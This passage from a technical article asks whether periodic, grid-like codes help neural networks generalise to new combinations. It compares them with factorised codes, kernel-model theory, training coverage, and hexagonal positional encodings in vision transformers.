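To solve "0 is to 2 as 3 is to what?", a network adds a phase shift of 2 to the phase for brightness 3. With the bent code, the resulting phase is 5, which is closer to the phase for brightness 4 than to the phase for brightness 5, the right answer. But the bent code also puts the top brightness settings further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish.

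This trade-off may sometimes be worthwhile. *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* argues that attention can stretch a space along the features that matter for a task, or remove a dimension altogether, so an abstract space needn't behave like physical space. Someone who has to sort birds by neck length alone gains nothing from representing leg length accurately. But a code shaped for that task would be a poor starting point for one that depends on both neck and leg length.

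When an enclosure changes shape, the grid modules of a single animal can stretch by different amounts. Klukas and colleagues take this to suggest that modules can receive different movement signals, as their proposal requires.

### Trees and one-way relations

Adding dimensions doesn't help with relations that violate the conditions on moves. Iyer and colleagues assume that their moves add up to the same total in any order and leave family trees to future work.

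A company has a director, A, and two managers, B and C. D and E report to B, while F and G report to C. The moves are "to the boss", "to the first report" and "to the second report".

"To the boss" leads from both B and C to A, so no move can reliably undo it. A phase shift cannot represent this move, because it always keeps different labels different. Order also matters, since "first report" then "second report" leads from A to E, while the reverse order leads to F. If the moves were phase shifts, both routes would end at the same label. "First report" also leads nowhere from D.

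The loss grows quickly with the size of the tree. Such a company has 1,024 people at the tenth level below the director. If each of the two downward moves is a fixed shift, a person's label depends only on how many times each move occurs on the way down. Those 1,024 people therefore share at most 11 labels.

One-way relations cause a different error. Two phases can label a raw egg and a boiled one, with boiling as the shift from the first to the second. But the reverse shift also exists, so a network planning with phases alone could plan to turn a boiled egg back into a raw one. It needs a separate record of which moves are possible, and the GCML learns one for its random networks.

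The GCML can represent a tree because it treats each direction of each link as a separate action. But moving from D to B and moving from F to C would then no longer share a rule, so learning one would not help the network learn the other.

The random-walk method provides a replacement for waves. For a random walk on the company tree, the eigenvectors of the successor representation include these patterns.

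| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's team against C's | 0 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D against E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| F against G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Alternating levels | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The natural basis for a tree therefore contains mostly contrasts between branches, some broad and some confined to one team. A network using these contrasts could tell D from E without learning anything it could use for F and G. Adding the two narrow contrasts gives 1, −1, 1, −1 for D to G, which separates first reports from second reports in both teams. This sum is also an eigenvector, so the random walk doesn't determine whether the network gets the reusable pattern or the two separate ones.

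A grid-like code could still represent part of a space that does not fit a grid. Nested brackets, for example, form a tree. In He and Wu's clock memory, the phases encode only the depth, where moves add up, while the stored records show which branch the network took at each level.

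## Whether periodicity adds anything to a factorised code

A code can split up what it represents by giving each variable, such as colour or shape, its own group of units, or by splitting a single variable into phases with several periods. A grid-like code for a lamp with two dials can do both, so a network's success with it doesn't show which split helped.

The table gives the number of units needed to label every pair of values of two variables.

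| Values per variable | One unit per pair | One unit per value | Phases in several periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 (periods 2, 3) | 36 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 (periods 2, 3, 5) | 900 | 60 | 20 |
| 2,310 (periods 2, 3, 5, 7, 11) | 5,336,100 | 4,620 | 56 |

With six values, separating the variables brings nearly all of the saving. Periods make a large difference only when each variable has many values.

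### Pricing coloured shapes

Suppose a shop sells three shapes in three colours, and each price is an amount for the colour plus an amount for the shape. A network trains on six of the nine prices and has to predict the other three.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 11 | 21 | held out |
| Green | held out | 22 | 32 |
| Blue | 14 | held out | 34 |

The code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, and the readout is linear. A red triangle and a green square together activate the same four units as a red square and a green triangle. Whatever the weights, therefore,

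output(red triangle) + output(green square) = output(red square) + output(green triangle).

This gives a red triangle a price of 21 + 32 − 22 = 31, which is correct, and the other two held-out prices follow in the same way. An equation of this kind prevented a linear readout from picking out one state of a grid-like code, but it helps here because the prices also satisfy it.

Periodicity contributes nothing to this result. A module of period 3 for the three colours would be identical to the existing three colour units. With six colours, numbered from red (0) through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet (5), periods 2 and 3 would save one unit, but they would also impose two rules that nothing about the colours justifies. Red and orange would together activate the same phases as green and blue, so the readout would have to give both pairs the same total price. If violet were missing from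 training, its predicted price would be yellow plus green minus red.

### What carries over to a new pair

The shop example works because each price is a sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved that for a broad class of models, sums are all that carries over to new pairs. These *kernel models* have a fixed representation, in which inputs with more parts in common are more alike, and they learn only a linear readout. On a pair from the training data, the output can be

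f₁(colour) + f₂(shape) + f₁₂(colour, shape).

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for that pair. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape.

This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose items A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model has to tell whether two items belong together. If the pairs are new, output(A, B) + output(D, E) must equal output(A, E) + output(D, B). The left side should be "same" twice and the right side "different" twice, so no choice of values works. Ranking is still possible, because a model can give each item a score and subtract one score from the other.

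Even on tasks that are sums, memorising can distort the answers. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorisation leak*. In one of their tasks, the model adds two numbers between −4 and 4 after training only on pairs that include certain numbers. Its answers to new pairs shrink by the factor

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many numbers appear in training with every possible partner, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes each number separately. If it encodes nothing else, S is 0.5 and m is 1. If S is 0.4 and only pairs containing 0 appear in training, m is 0.67, so the model answers 2 + 1 with 2. With four such numbers in training, m rises to 0.89.

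Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers that added the values of two pictures. In the convolutional networks, the shrinkage was greater when the two digits were close together, because the network then encoded them more as a unit.

They also describe a *shortcut bias* in another task, where a context signal determines which of two features decides the category. When they withheld a whole quarter of the feature combinations, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. The deep networks relied on the context and did worse than chance on the withheld quarter, but better than chance when fewer combinations were withheld.

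Both failures can occur with perfectly separated inputs. They help explain why, as *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* notes, factorised representations haven't brought the expected gains on unfamiliar data.

### What training has to cover

Every part has to appear in training, but that isn't enough. Suppose the shop sells red and green things only as circles and squares, and blue and white things only as triangles and stars. Raising the amounts for red and green by 5 and lowering those for circles and squares by 5 leaves every known price unchanged but raises the predicted price of a red triangle by 5. The known prices therefore don't determine the price of a red triangle. Some training items have to combine parts from both groups.

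Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested both conditions on ordinary multilayer networks. Each task combined a few modules from a fixed set, and the network received a description of the task along with its input. The networks generalised worse when some modules never appeared in training, when groups of modules never mixed, or when some modules were rare, but not when a few modules were very common.

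When coverage was good, the form of the task description hardly mattered. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks' outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on withheld tasks, whether the description listed the modules, scrambled them or consisted only of worked examples. None of these networks needed a grid code. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules, but they didn't prove that training will find this solution.

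A network can learn to perform all the possible tasks after training on a small fraction of them. If a task consists of T steps with D options each, there are Dᵀ possible tasks, or 100,000 for five steps with ten options. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports a proof that training on D tasks, up to a logarithmic factor, can be enough to generalise to all of them. Generalisation can still fail if the training tasks are badly chosen.

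Pictures are harder, because the network has to find the variables first. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used the same arrangement as the shop table, with three values per property and two training combinations for each value. Their networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but often failed on new ones. For digits in coloured pictures, recognition accuracy fell by about 78% on new combinations. They also proved that two combinations per value are enough if the network's features for the two properties add and meet an independence condition. In practice, networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive features only when they saw more than about three quarters of the combinations, and accuracy on new combinations then exceeded 90% on most datasets.

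Uselis and colleagues also found that drops of 60–80% remained with four times as many pictures of the same combinations. This is weaker evidence against large datasets than it seems, because each value appeared in only one combination in that test. A network could identify the shape in every training picture from its colour alone, and more pictures of the same combinations couldn't separate the two.

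### The geometry of networks that generalise

In a 2026 paper on vision embeddings, Uselis and colleagues showed what form a representation must take for a linear readout to handle every new combination of properties. They assumed two-valued properties and standard training by gradient descent, and required the readout to give the same predictions whichever permitted training set it learned from. Under these conditions, an item's representation must be a sum of one vector per property, and changing one property must move the representation at right angles to the change produced by any other. The proof covers training on just over half of all combinations, and on a small set of one item plus a variant for each property.

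Pretrained vision models meet these conditions only partly. Sums of separate vectors explained about 40–60% of the relevant variation in models such as CLIP and DINO. With readouts trained on 10% of the combinations, models that fitted this additive form better also did better on unseen combinations. This correlation doesn't show that the geometry caused the better performance.

The theorem leaves open whether a code is periodic. It constrains how the vectors for colour relate to those for shape, but not how the vectors for different colours relate to one another. The code could satisfy the condition whether the values of one variable lie along a line, around a circle or on several circles with different periods. Uselis and colleagues also proved that the representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are properties, however many values each property has. A precise enough unit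 could therefore encode a whole variable without any periods.

### When single units specialise

A factorised code needs separate groups of units, which networks don't always form. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out when they should. Its theory covers networks that must reproduce their input through a linear code, keep activity non-negative, and use as little energy as possible.

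Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1. A unit that follows one of them needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going below zero. A unit's energy use is the square of its baseline, so two specialised units use 1 + 1 = 2. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, a unit that follows their sum needs a baseline of 2 and uses 4. If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a baseline of 1 and uses 1.

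The best code uses specialised units when the data reach the corners of the joint range, even if the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single corner point changed the best code from specialised to mixed. They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. One network had to report which of nine regions of an image contained a bright pixel and where in that region it was. Removing the data at the corners of the joint range made the units heavily mixed, but removing the data along the diagonal did not.

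The lamp test withholds the middle of the grid and keeps its corners, so a network of this kind should still represent each dial with its own units. Separate units don't guarantee success on the withheld states, because a later layer can mix the dials again, as happened in the spot-drawing experiment by Liang and colleagues. Mixed units aren't necessarily a failure either, because in this theory a linear readout recovers both variables exactly from a mixed code.

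Dorrell and colleagues extend the argument to variables that run around a circle, so the same principle applies to a periodic code. They also use it to explain why rewards distort grid cells in some experiments but not others. On their account, the distortion depends on whether the reward and the animal's position vary over their full joint range.

### Variables that interact

Keeping variables apart sometimes loses information the task needs. Suppose an agent wants to know whether it is early or late in the day. Bright light is 90% likely on early summer mornings and late winter mornings, and 10% likely otherwise. Green leaves are 90% likely in summer and 10% likely in winter. The agent sees bright light and green leaves.

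An agent that considers season and time together concludes that there is an 82% probability that it is early. An agent that keeps separate beliefs about season and time learns about the season from the leaves, but nothing about the time. Bright light is equally likely early and late when averaged over the seasons, so this agent's belief that it is early stays at 50%.

Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, measures this loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs about the variable that matters,

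factorisation regret = Σ P_joint(r) log [P_joint(r) / P_separate(r)],

where the sum runs over the variable's possible values r. In the example, it is about 0.32 bits. It would be zero if the variables didn't interact.

Schwarcz compared two kinds of recurrent network on tasks with a controlled amount of regret. A fully trained network reached the best possible accuracy. An echo state network, which has random internal connections and trains only its readout, did only as well as an agent with separate beliefs. Like that agent, it sometimes came to assign high confidence to a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. The accuracy gap between the two networks disappeared when only one variable mattered.

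In a further experiment, a network learned a set of vectors for each variable that determined how that variable interacted with others. Schwarcz set aside 10% of the variables. During training, at most one of these appeared at a time, and never as the variable to infer. In the test, every variable came from this group. The network handled the new combinations, but only if the world contained enough variables to learn from. Schwarcz told the network which variables were relevant and tested it only on pairs.

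This kind of generalisation needs a rule for how familiar variables interact, and splitting each variable into phases wouldn't supply that rule. If the agent keeps separate beliefs about season and time, it loses the same information whether its code for each is periodic or not. The study doesn't compare periodic codes with non-periodic ones.

### Training and scale instead of a special code

Much of the modern debate stems from the failures of recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. In 2023 they reported human-like systematic generalisation in a network trained by *meta-learning*, in which practice on many tasks teaches a network how to deal with a new one. They achieved this by changing what the network practised, without using a grid code.

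Another approach builds the separation into the network. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) describes a learning rule that helps match modules to the parts of a task. When inputs consisted of several pictures side by side, the rule made each module sensitive to a single picture before any training on the task itself. These are modules in the ordinary engineering sense and have no repeating pattern.

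Researchers disagree about how much network size alone improves generalisation. Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks consistently generalised better once they were trained on enough varied tasks, but *COGITAO* (2025) reports no clear improvement on new combinations of visual operations as transformers grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. Those transformers were all trained on 100,000 examples, so a lack of varied data could explain the difference. Larger networks probably make better use of varied data but can't make up for a lack of it.

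Redhardt and colleagues also studied models that generate images from text, using requests such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The models succeeded more often on types of request whose parts a linear readout could recover from the models' internal activity. This relationship explained 49% to 76% of the variation in success across request types, depending on the model.

Language models can also form new combinations after further training. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes models trained on this game by reinforcement learning, with one family of expressions withheld, including A/B + C and all its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The models still learned to produce these forms. They also solved some problems with six numbers, more than they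 had been trained on. For about 40% of these problems, at least one of 32 attempts was correct.

This is a strict test, because the training on the game left out a whole family of structures. But it doesn't show that periodicity is unnecessary, because language models often represent numbers partly by phases before such training begins. The Countdown models may therefore have used a periodic code for the arithmetic while learning the structures in some other way.

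### Rows and columns against hexagons

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and needs a code for their positions. The usual two-dimensional rotary encoding represents row and column separately, like two sets of band cells. In their 2026 study of band and grid cells, Chu and colleagues compared this axis-by-axis code with hexagonal ones. Their comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the grid pattern itself helps an artificial network.

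The axis-by-axis code distorts distance because the positional similarity of two patches eight steps apart depends on whether they lie along a row or a diagonal. Chu and colleagues measured how much similarity varied with direction, relative to its average. Over distances of 1 to 16 patches, this variation was 0.0465 for the axis-by-axis code and 0.0056 for their best hexagonal code.

The hexagonal pattern alone accounts for only part of this improvement. Three directions 120° apart gave a distortion of 0.0500, slightly worse than rows and columns. This fell to 0.0287 when Chu and colleagues matched the frequency range to that of the axis-by-axis code. It reached 0.0056 only when they also rotated the three directions by a different angle in each attention head.

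The table gives recognition accuracy in per cent. "Turned" means that the directions differ from head to head.

| Dataset | Rows and columns | Three directions, not turned | Two directions, turned | Three directions, turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 64.77 | 63.60 | 64.41 | 65.14 |
| Fingerprints (SOCOFing) | 96.16 | 94.81 | 95.43 | 96.58 |
| Palm prints (Tongji-Palm) | 77.97 | 81.47 | 81.67 | 82.23 |
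| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 91.41 | 70.62 | 91.53 | 90.64 |
| Retinal scans (OCTMNIST) | 74.00 | 74.10 | 75.00 | 73.50 |

On each of the five datasets, the better of the two turned codes beat rows and columns, by 0.1 to 4.3 percentage points, but no single hexagonal code did so on all five. The version with three turned directions did worse than rows and columns on satellite images and retinal scans, and without turning, accuracy on satellite images fell by about 21 points. Each figure comes from one training run, so the three gains of less than half a point could easily be chance, and only the gain on palm prints is large.

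All the codes in the table are periodic, so comparing them shows the effect of the pattern's shape. Chu and colleagues also tested ordinary learned positions, which have no built-in periods. These scored 85.53% on palm prints and 94.67% on satellite images, better than every code in the table, but did worse on the other three datasets. Chu and colleagues suggest that absolute positions are more useful when every image has the same alignment or scale, while rotary codes suit objects that can appear anywhere.

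The study didn't test new combinations. The networks had to recognise the same categories or people as in training, and training withheld no pairing of features or positions. On a test of new combinations, rows and columns might even have an advantage. They contribute a row term plus a column term to attention, and this sum is the form that carries over to new pairs in the theory of Lippl and Stachenfeld. Hexagonal directions represent distance more evenly because they mix rows with columns.

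### Where periodicity should matter

When each variable has its own units, the code represents a new pair of values as a combination of familiar values. Encoding a variable with several periods does the same for a new value of that variable, which becomes a combination of familiar phases. Periodicity should therefore matter most over long ranges, where training can't cover every value. The copying network of Guo and colleagues benefited in this way on strings longer than those it was trained on.

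An ordinary coordinate can also take new values, so the advantage of a periodic code depends on how many units a network has and how precise they are. If one unit's activity runs from 0 to 1 with an error of 0.01, it can't reliably separate 2,310 values. Modules with periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 can label the same values, and none of them has to distinguish more than 11 phases. A network gains little from periodicity if its units are precise, or if it has many units and a short range to cover.

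Exact arithmetic, such as addition on a 12-hour clock, is a further case. If the code has one unit for each value of each number, a kernel model can't learn a score for the answer 0 that works on new pairs. The pairs 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 should both give 0, while 0 + 6 and 6 + 0 should not, but the first two pairs together activate the same units as the last two.

If the code instead uses periods 3 and 4, each phase becomes a separate part. The sum 5 + 8 may be new, but its period-3 phases (2 and 2) also occur together in 2 + 8, and its period-4 phases (1 and 0) in 1 + 4. A model can learn from such pairs how the phases add in each module, and then score each answer by how many of its phases are right. For 5 + 8, only the answer 1 has both phases right. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem implies that a kernel model can represent this rule, though the memorisation leak could still distort what it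 learns.

Periodicity doesn't help when phases have no meaning for the task. Colours in a shop, kinds of animal and names in a family have no regular steps between them, so a shared phase groups items that have nothing else in common. For these variables, separate units, a suitable readout and training examples that connect the parts can be enough to generalise to new combinations, and periodicity would only restrict what the readout can learn.
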